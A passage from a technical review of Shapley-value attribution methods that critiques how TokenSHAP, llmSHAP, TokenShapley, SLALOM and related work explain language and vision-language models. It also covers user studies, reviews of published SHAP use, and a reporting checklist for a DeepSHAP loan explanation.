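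M4 contains no Shapley estimators, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. The most closely related method it includes is Integrated Gradients, which generally scored higher than SmoothGrad except on vision transformers. In the 2026 pointing game, SmoothGrad also scored higher than Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16, by 0.85 to 0.64, but it did so on ResNet-50 as well. Li and colleagues found that no method was reliably the most faithful, even within one family of networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network designs and likewise found that different test settings can produce different rankings.

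Including explanations known to be worthless is a simple way to check a metric. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, added three dummy methods, such as random maps, to nine real ones to show the limits of 14 metrics. If a metric doesn't rank random maps at the bottom, its ranking of KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP means little. ABPC passed this check with Li and colleagues' random pixels, but on MoRF the random pixels scored close to Grad-CAM.

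None of these benchmarks gave all the Shapley estimators the same players, filler and background data, so their rankings compare complete software configurations. An experimenter could match KernelSHAP's players by summing the pixel attributions of DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP within each superpixel and removing whole superpixels in the deletion test. Only user studies can show whether a better rank makes an explanation more useful to people.

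## Studies of language models

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes text by choosing one token at a time. To apply the Shapley formula to it, the user must decide which pieces of text count as players, how to remove them, and which number to divide among the players.

### Players and removal

Treating each token as a player gives the most detail, but a long document has thousands of tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues) reports token-level explanations of long documents in minutes, and explanations that treat whole documents as players within seconds. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady) keeps words as players but uses only coalitions that fit the sentence's grammatical structure. This changes the quantity being estimated, because the Shapley value averages over all coalitions.

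The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it. Deleting "film" from "The film is not good" makes the sentence ungrammatical, while deleting "not" reverses its meaning but keeps it fluent. Deletion also moves later words to earlier positions. Replacing the word with a mask token preserves the positions, but suits only models trained with one. Blocking attention to the removed token also leaves every other token in place. The model may respond to the odd input instead of the missing information, as with grey patches in photographs.

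### A fixed answer or a new one

Suppose a model reads a list of symptoms and answers "flu". One possible value function is the probability that the model gives to "flu" when it sees only the symptoms in the coalition. The network calculates this probability from the prompt by ordinary arithmetic, so the same coalition always has the same value, apart from rounding. For a longer answer $y$, the user adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

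$$v(S) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x_S$ is the prompt with only the players in $S$. One run of the network gives all the terms, because the answer is already known. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also explains the probability of a fixed token, but without using the Shapley formula. Its main comparison covers nine other methods, none of them a Shapley estimator.

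The other common choice is to let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar that answer is to the original. This works even if the company selling access to the model doesn't reveal its probabilities. But the software normally draws each token at random from the model's distribution, so the same coalition can produce different answers. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the software always pick the most probable token. This should make the coalition's value deterministic, but a rounding difference can still change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

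Similarity can also be a poor measure of meaning. TF-IDF similarity, a common version, compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. It treats "flu" and "influenza" as unrelated but rates "The patient has malaria" and "The patient does not have malaria" as similar. Even with a better measure, an attribution shows only that a symptom kept the answer close to the original, not which other diagnosis the model would have given without it.

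Neither workaround is necessary if the output is itself a number. *Shapley in Context* (2026) treats a language model's output for financial text as a measure of risk and divides it using baseline Shapley values. The paper calls these values reliable because they preserve certain axioms inspired by finance. The axioms constrain how the method divides the output, but they cannot show that the chosen baseline suits the question.

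### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) defines the value of a coalition of tokens as the TF-IDF similarity between the model's answer to those tokens and its answer to the full prompt. It runs the model on the prompt with each token deleted in turn, and on a random sample of other coalitions. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't.

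TokenSHAP's calculation leaves out the Shapley weights. If the sample contained every coalition, each would count equally, and the result would be the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. In Shapley's glove market, the Banzhaf values are 3/4 for the left glove and 1/4 for each right glove, a ratio of 3 to 1, while the Shapley values have a ratio of 4 to 1. TokenSHAP rescales its scores at the end, but this cannot correct the ratio.

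With no random coalitions, the score of token $i$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v(N \setminus \{j\}) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The published pseudocode limits the total number of prompts to $n$, so it never draws a random coalition. It therefore ranks the tokens exactly as removing them one at a time would, and two tokens that can replace each other both get low scores. Horovicz and Goldshmidt probably meant $n$ to be the minimum number of prompts.

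The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they got lower scores than the original words. The original words scored higher by an average of 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests that chance alone can produce differences about half as large as TokenSHAP's. The test also assumes that the inserted words don't affect the model's answer, although a strange word may well change it.

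In a second experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that including every version of the prompt with one token deleted made estimates from small samples more stable. They compared the estimates with "true Shapley values", but if they calculated those using the same unweighted formula, the comparison shows only that the method approaches its own limit. They also claim better agreement with human judgments, but they did not measure this in either experiment.

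### When one coalition has two values

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which Shapley axioms survive when the model's answers are random. They compare four methods:

- The standard method applies the Shapley formula and asks the model for a new answer every time a coalition appears in the calculation.
- The cached method stores the first answer for each coalition and uses it again.
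- The sliding-window method computes Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring players.
- The counterfactual method removes one player at a time from the full prompt.

In the sum of the attributions, the value of every coalition except the empty and full ones appears with a plus sign for some players and a minus sign for others. Additivity depends on these terms cancelling, and they no longer cancel if the model gives a different answer each time it is run on the same coalition.

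For example, a prompt might contain two symptoms, $a$ and $b$. The empty prompt has value 0, the full prompt 1, and $b$ alone 0.2. The value of $a$ alone is either 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its average is 0.6.

| Calculation | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of $a$ alone (0.6) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| New draws: 0.8 when crediting $a$, 0.4 when crediting $b$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
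| Cached draw of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cached draw of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Caching restores the total by reusing one draw for each coalition, but neither cached result matches the attributions for the average values. Caching does not make any single attribution less uncertain, because the formula for one player uses each coalition only once. It only makes the errors in different players' attributions offset one another. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise, but the total is still not exact if the calculation draws new answers each time.

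#### Sliding windows

For ten players, caching also reduces the number of answers needed from the standard method's 10,240 to 1,024. Moving a window of three players along the prompt one step at a time requires at most 64 answers if the calculation reuses answers within each window. Each player's attribution is its average over all the windows that contain it.

Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to show that windows break additivity even when the values are not random. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are each worth 1, all four players together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Windows of two players cover $a$ and $b$, then $b$ and $c$, then $c$ and $d$.

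In the first window, $a$ and $b$ produce 1 together and nothing alone, so each gets 1/2. In the second, $b$ and $c$ likewise get 1/2 each. In the third, $c$ and $d$ get nothing. Averaging gives 1/2 to $a$, 1/2 to $b$, 1/4 to $c$ and 0 to $d$, which sum to 5/4 instead of 2. Symmetry also fails, since $a$ and $c$ have the same role in the game but get different values.

This calculation treats the players outside the window as absent, whereas the published algorithm keeps them present. Following the algorithm gives a different result:

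| Calculation | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Outside players absent, as in the proof | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Outside players present, as in the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |

The conclusion holds either way, but the total is too low in one version and too high in the other.

#### Credit for a symptom that does nothing

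Naudot and colleagues state that the null player axiom holds for all four methods, even with random answers. Their proof assumes that adding the player leaves every observed value unchanged, and they describe the result as "if observed, then guaranteed". The result is correct under that assumption, but the assumption will rarely hold when answers vary.

Suppose that a symptom has no effect on the probabilities of the model's answers, and that every coalition's similarity score is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. The answers with and without the symptom are drawn separately, so their scores differ with probability 0.5. The symptom's attribution averages zero over many runs, but its standard deviation across runs is about 0.12 with four symptoms and 0.04 with ten. Caching the answers does not remove this noise, because the coalitions with and without the symptom are cached separately. It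 would repeat the same random error each time someone used the stored answers.

The proof of symmetry has the same limit. Both axioms hold for the average values, but not reliably for the numbers from one run.

#### The test on GPT-4.1 mini

Naudot and colleagues tried the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The symptoms were the players. A second model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the value of a coalition was the cosine similarity between its answer and the answer to the full prompt.

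The researchers used the standard method's attributions as a "gold standard" and measured how closely the other methods' attributions matched them. The cached method stayed closest across different numbers of symptoms, the counterfactual method fluctuated most, and the method with a window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially for the standard and cached methods and roughly linearly for the other two.

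However, the gold standard is a single random run. The cached method estimates the same quantity with the same amount of noise, so a difference between their results does not show which is closer to the average. A better reference would average many answers for each coalition. The test also covers only one model and one kind of prompt, and Naudot and colleagues present it mainly as an illustration of their theory.

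### Exact values for a simpler model

Another way to avoid random answers is to replace the language model with something easier to calculate. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces a word in an answer back to tokens in the documents that the model read. For every token in the documents, it stores a numerical summary of the words just before it. To explain a word in the answer, it finds the stored summary most similar to the text leading up to that word. A coalition of document tokens is worth 1 if its best match is followed by the same word, and 0 otherwise.

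Suppose the answer contains "1998" and the three closest matches in the documents are followed, from closest to farthest, by "1998", "2003" and "1998". These tokens have Shapley values of 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The value for "2003" is negative because it blocks the third token whenever the first is absent.

The calculation is exact and fast, but it gives the Shapley values of the matching procedure. Xiao and colleagues never remove a token from the language model's prompt to see whether the answer changes. If the model produced the date from its training without using the documents, the attributions could look the same.

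Most validation of Shapley-based methods for language models doesn't test whether the model relied on the text they identify. TokenShapley, for example, was tested on 1,319 questions from a dataset where people had marked the source of each key phrase. For answers by the model Llama 3, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time. A method that compares the model's internal states scored 83.9%. These results show that TokenShapley is good at finding supporting text, which is useful for checking facts, but they don't show that Llama 3 used that text to produce its answers.

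In one test, Xiao and colleagues did measure reliance, by removing the highest-ranked sentences from news articles and recording how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of sentences, produced a fall of 1.38 for Llama 3 with 64 samples and 0.88 with 8, compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite directly optimises this measure. However, this is also the measure that most directly tests what the model used.

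*MaxShapley* (2025) simplifies the Shapley calculation for search engines that write an answer from several web sources, and treats each source as a player. If a language model judges a new answer for every coalition, its judgments can vary with the wording and the order of the sources. *MaxShapley* instead uses a language model to split the original answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. This makes the attributions more stable, but they again measure support for the answer rather than the effect of removing a source.

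### Transformers and additive functions

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that the design of transformers, the networks behind most language models, makes them a poor match for attribution methods. They prove that a transformer without information about word positions cannot represent additive functions, in which each token adds its own fixed amount to the output, except for trivial ones such as a constant function.

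The proof uses a text that repeats one word $k$ times. Attention takes a weighted average of a vector $u$ that the network computes for each token. The copies are identical, so each has weight $1/k$, and the average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\,u = u$$

The result and the network's output are the same for one copy as for ten, but an additive function's output would have to change with every extra copy.

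Real transformers receive information about positions, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained three common models on artificial reviews in which the words' contributions were additive. The models gave almost constant outputs for texts that repeated "perfect", while small ReLU networks learned the additive rule fairly well.

The researchers then used KernelSHAP to explain these outputs. Under the rule that generated the data, each copy of "perfect" contributes 1.5. For the transformers BERT and GPT-2, the attributions were above 1.5 for short texts and below it for long ones. Correct Shapley values for such a network follow the same pattern. If the output is 3 for any number of copies and 0 for an empty text, each of $k$ copies gets $3/k$, which is 3 for a single copy and 0.5 for each of six. The attributions therefore reflected what the transformers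 had learned, which differed from the rule.

The theorem therefore rules out using a transformer's Shapley attributions to predict its output for other texts by adding up the scores of the words that remain. The ReLU network in the worked example showed the same problem, since $b$ had an attribution of 0.5 but removing it lowered the output by 1. The theorem does not make the Shapley values themselves wrong, because the formula applies to any value function, additive or not.

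Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative, SLALOM, which gives each token a value score $v$ and an importance score $s$ that determines the token's weight in an average.

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of 4, "film" has a value of 0, and both are equally important. The output is 4 for "great", 0 for "film" and 2 for "great film". If the output for an empty text is 0, the Shapley values are 3 for "great" and −1 for "film". The −1 is correct because "film" dilutes the effect of "great", but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "film" as a negative word. SLALOM gives each word separate scores for value and importance, which distinguishes dilution from negative meaning.

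When the researchers removed up to ten tokens and used each method to predict the change in output, the most accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. KernelSHAP did about as well as the other methods that give each token a single score. In a test that used only the ranking of the tokens, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM both scored 0.032 on average (lower is better), while LIME scored 0.094. Shapley values can therefore rank words well even if their sums predict changes in output poorly.

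### Features inside GPT-2

Some researchers want to explain a model through its internal activity instead of its words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP values for such features predict the effect of changing those features.

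Xie and Al-Moubayed used 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 units. They used SHAP to explain the outputs of these probes rather than GPT-2 itself.

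For the interventions, by contrast, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this raised the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They tested 116 features that had a non-zero coefficient in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table shows rank correlations between each score and the measured effects.

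| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Coefficient | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Hidden layer | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP values had a modest but statistically significant correlation with the size of the effect, and no significant correlation with its direction. A probe may also rely on a feature that the rest of GPT-2 does not use, or the reverse. The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so estimation error cannot explain its low correlations.

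The signs also failed for a simpler reason. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's coefficient times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same reviews, so this difference is mostly chance, and so is the sign of the averaged SHAP value. The other probe has the same problem, because swapping the input and the background reverses the sign of every attribution. The coefficient avoids this problem and predicted direction best.

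SHAP values for single sentences are not averaged. Among active features in 100 sentences, their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other probe. These correlations are weak, but better than those of the averaged values, which were negative.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others fairly well, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. The background probably matters too, because most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature that the deletion has switched off resembles the background and gets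 little credit.

### Models that read images and text

A model that answers questions about images may say that bananas are yellow even when the image shows bananas of another colour. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use Shapley values to measure how much each answer depends on the question alone. They treat question tokens and image regions as the players and remove players by blocking attention.

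The value function uses the probabilities of fixed answer options, so it involves no random answers. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the model's probabilities when it sees only the text, and $p_S$ those for a coalition $S$. The value is

$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A positive attribution means that a player pulls the answer towards the text-only one. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 with the text alone, 0.5 with no players and 0.2 with all of them, the attributions sum to about −0.78, so the full input has pulled the answer away from what the text alone suggests.

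Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combine the average attributions of text and image into one score, called language prior bias. To calculate it quickly, they trained an explainer similar to FastSHAP. It took 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions, and its bias scores correlated at about 0.99 with KernelSHAP's. This comparison covers only the combined score, and errors for single words or image regions can cancel in the averages, so it does not show that the explainer's detailed maps are equally accurate.

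The main validation used images that contradict common sense. Across nine models and 7,578 answers, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. On two sets of more ordinary questions, the score was much worse at identifying one model's errors (0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance).

The strong result depends partly on the design of the benchmark. Common sense usually suggests the wrong answer to its questions, so a model that stays close to its text-only answer will usually be wrong. The undivided total $v(N)$ already measures this closeness, so comparing its predictions with those of the bias score would show how much the Shapley values add.

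Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also retrained eight models to lower their bias scores. Seven improved, and average accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than with the same training without the score. For the retraining, they treated the whole text and the whole image as two players and computed exact Shapley values from four runs, so the gain supports the score but not the detailed attributions.

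A final experiment tested short instructions, found by search, that lowered the score on questions one model had answered wrongly. These corrected 113 of 374 answers, compared with 7 for a fixed neutral instruction. The questions had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer made it right. A fair test would also count how many correct answers the same search makes wrong.

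## Studies of users and of published practice

Accurate attributions are of little use if people misread them or don't make better decisions with them. User studies test how people respond to attributions, and reviews of published papers show what researchers conclude from them.

### Eight versions of the Shapley value in fraud review

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether the choice of value function matters to the people who read the explanations. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company. The study's 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a real card-payment dataset and four benchmark datasets on credit, income and maternal health.

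For each case, participants saw the data and a model's risk score. Some cases came with no explanation, while the others included a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences describing them. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called any explanation clear or confusing. Each participant saw different versions of the Shapley value in random order, without knowing which was which.

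| Stand-ins for absent inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top input matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Marginal, all from one background case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Marginal, each input drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
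| Counterfactual (altered cases with a different decision) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

The accuracy, confidence and clarity columns contain odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The baseline is reviews without an explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average explanation for clarity. For example, if half the reviews without an explanation reached a certain level of confidence, a ratio of 1.58 would mean that 61% of reviews with an explanation reached it. The statistical model adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience.

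No version of the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. For the version with the best accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they would be right between 77% and 87% of the time with one. Explanations did not speed up the typical review, and those with a baseline of zeros made it about 16% longer.

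The averages, conditional and counterfactual versions each raised the odds of higher confidence by about half or more. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which means trusting a program's advice too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is concerning, but it isn't direct evidence of that bias. A direct test would check whether people follow a wrong score more often when they see an explanation. Participants made far more mistakes when the score was wrong, but this result combines reviews with and without explanations.

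Estimation error may also have influenced the results. The attributions came from neural networks trained in the same way as FastSHAP's explainer, and the last column of the table shows how often they picked the same top input as a long KernelSHAP run. Agreement was lowest for the conditional and counterfactual versions, which also had the largest effects on confidence, so participants apparently became more confident after reading explanations that often named the wrong top input. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to how each is defined, but the estimates for these two are too inaccurate to be sure.

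#### Benchmark scores and human ratings

Participants rated the two versions that did best on standard benchmarks as the most confusing of the eight. The version using zeros had the best deletion score, and the one using cases with scores in a chosen range had the best insertion score and the most concentrated attributions.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared metrics with ratings case by case. No standard metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when the attributions were concentrated on a few inputs, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to understand. The display may be part of the reason, since the metrics covered all the inputs (up to 54) while participants saw only four bars.

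The models being explained were logistic regression and LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees, so the study is only indirect evidence about neural networks. The findings on confidence could well carry over to a network that scores the same kind of table, because participants would see the same screen. The benchmark results are less likely to transfer, because they depend on how a model responds to altered inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also warn that results may differ for images and text.

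### User studies with neural networks

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a benefit from a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease. Six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs under three conditions: alone, with the network's answer and its confidence, and with both of these plus boxes around up to twelve regions that had contributed most to the answer.

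The second condition matters because seeing a good answer can help doctors even if the explanation adds nothing, so only the difference between the second and third conditions measures the value of the boxes. The study was small, and three of the six doctors were also among its authors. Its network computes the evidence from each region as part of its normal operation, so the boxes did not depend on Shapley estimates. The benefit therefore supports showing doctors where the evidence lies, but provides little information about SHAP.

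People can also use explanations to learn how a network behaves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants studied a classifier's decisions on example images and then tried to predict its decisions on new ones. In one experiment with 242 participants, those who had trained with uninformative explanations predicted the classifier's decisions less well than those who had trained without explanations. Poor attributions can therefore do harm, so estimation error and missing software rules are a practical problem for users.

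Among these studies, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi's *MorphoSHAP* (2026) is the closest to the methods in this field. Their method uses KernelSHAP, with connected shapes in the image, such as a round clock face or a long, narrow wing, as the players. They tested it on 150 photographs with 43 participants, in 976 trials. Participants saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation had highlighted, and guessed what the object was. In a separate task, they chose the explanation they found easiest to interpret.

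| Method | Correct guesses | Chosen as easiest to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT (Shapley values for nested regions) | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP (Shapley values for nested rectangles) | 81.6% | not reported |

The choice of players affected how people responded to Shapley explanations, and participants decided fastest with MorphoSHAP. But the guessing task mainly measures whether the object is recognisable, not whether the network relied on it. Preference is also a poor substitute for a test of understanding, since Grad-CAM had the most correct guesses but the fewest votes. These figures compare explanations only with one another, so they do not show that any of them was better than no explanation.

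*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests why studies reach different conclusions. It reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system helped people judge texts, and measures the value of an explanation by how much it raises their accuracy. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive texts. The possible gain differed greatly between the two experiments, because it depends on how much people can already work out without the explanation. The analysis applies to explanations in general, not just Shapley values.

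The same reasoning may explain the result in fraud review. Participants already had the score and the data, and the attributions showed them only which inputs had moved the score. Knowing this helps someone correct a wrong score only if they can recognise a bad reason for it.

Many technical papers do not test whether their explanations are useful. *Clinical Validation of Explainable Deep Learning Model*, for example, calls SHAP effective for explaining a network that predicts deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital, but leaves it to further studies to test whether such explanations improve patients' outcomes.

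### What published papers conclude from SHAP

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. In 77 of them (42.5%), the authors treated attributions as evidence about the real outcome instead of the model's prediction. For example, a researcher might conclude that high prices make customers leave, when the SHAP values show only that high prices raise the predicted probability of leaving. The rate was 16.1% in leading journals (9 of 56 papers), which implies 54% among the rest (68 of 125).

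Besides causal claims, Wang and colleagues counted statements of association, such as "X is associated with higher Y", if they referred to the real outcome. The share of papers that present attributions as causes could therefore be much lower than 42.5%.

The sample and the classification have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues stopped searching for the general part of the sample once they had 150 suitable papers, so that part is not a random selection. They used a language model to help classify the papers and settled disagreements by hand. Their criteria for misuse require a severity score of 4, but the published instructions to the language model only allow scores from 1 to 3. Another group would therefore be unable to repeat the classification exactly from this description.

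Wang and colleagues tested how often attributions match the real relationships between inputs and outcomes, using 81 simulated datasets with known rules. They changed one input at a time and checked whether its attribution moved in the same direction as the true outcome. They also compared the attributions' ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The attributions often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Correlated inputs were the main cause. Attributions were more trustworthy when several equally accurate models agreed on them, so researchers can use disagreement as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

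Sarpong and Commey describe a related mistake in applied papers, the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. The impossibility theorems show that an attribution cannot support this claim without further knowledge of the network.

#### Plots, statistics and definitions

Kim, Lee and Seo (2024), in *CLE-SH*, found 38 biomedical papers from the first week of April 2024 that used SHAP, and could read 33 of them. Of these, 28 included a summary plot, which shows the attributions of the leading inputs for all patients. Only one paper applied a statistical method to its SHAP values, and it did so for a purpose other than checking them. Among the papers that showed only some of their inputs, 15% used a method to select them. Most of the others chose a number such as 10, 15 or 20 without justifying it.

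Kim and colleagues' software package runs statistical tests on SHAP values, for instance to check whether the average attribution in a group of patients differs from zero. These tests account only for variation between patients. With enough patients, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, although a new background sample or a retrained network might reverse the ranking.

A newer review, *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covered 77 studies with 98 models. Forty of the models needed a separate explanation method, and 18 of those combined SHAP with an ensemble, a group of models such as boosted trees. Sun and colleagues found that incomplete definitions of the inputs and missing reasons for the choice of explanation made the results hard for doctors to interpret. For example, an attribution to "antibiotics"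 is of little use if the paper doesn't say whether they were given before or after the operation.

The main figures in these three reviews concern interpretation, plots, statistics and choice of method. They do not measure how often papers omit the background data, software version or estimator settings that other researchers need to reproduce the results.

### A reporting checklist for a DeepSHAP result

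Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that papers should report with their attributions. The table applies them to an imagined case in which a bank uses DeepSHAP to explain why its network refused a loan.

| Item | Report for the imagined case |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on 10,000 past loans; the output is the default score before conversion to a probability |
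| 2. Inputs and display | Sixteen columns; attributions of categories summed within each column; signs kept |
| 3. Reference | 1,000 past applicants drawn at random |
| 4. Value function | Marginal, with all absent inputs from the same background applicant |
| 5. Path or coalitions | No sampled coalitions; Rescale rule, averaged over the background |
| 6. Axioms | Additivity holds; the attributions may differ from the exact Shapley values |
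| 7. Approximation and uncertainty | Largest additivity error 0.000002; ranges over ten other background samples; difference from a long permutation-sampling run |
| 8. Sanity check | Attributions change completely when random weights replace the trained ones |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deletion score, and largest change in the attributions after small changes to the input |
| 10. Known problems | Income and savings are correlated; the Rescale rule is biased |

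Some items provide stronger evidence than others. An explanation that fails the check with random weights cannot be describing what the network learned. But passing is easy. DeepSHAP, for example, would normally pass even with a missing rule for ReLU layers, because its attributions would still depend on the weights. The comparison with permutation sampling in item 7 is more informative because it measures the bias directly.

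The checklist does not ask for the trained weights or for the name and version of the software. To get the same numbers, another researcher would need:

- the trained weights and the code that prepares the data;
- the applicant's sixteen values;
- the 1,000 background applicants themselves, not just the random seed that selected them;
- the names and versions of the attribution package and the deep-learning library, with any settings that differ from the defaults;
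- a list of the non-linear layers and the rule used for each;
- the numerical precision and type of hardware;
- the original attributions with enough digits for comparison, and the size of difference that counts as rounding error.

A bank cannot normally publish its customers' records, but it can give an auditor access to them. It could also publish an invented applicant and background dataset so outsiders can at least check the software. People can deliberately manipulate explanations, so an auditor should recompute the attributions instead of relying on the bank's report.
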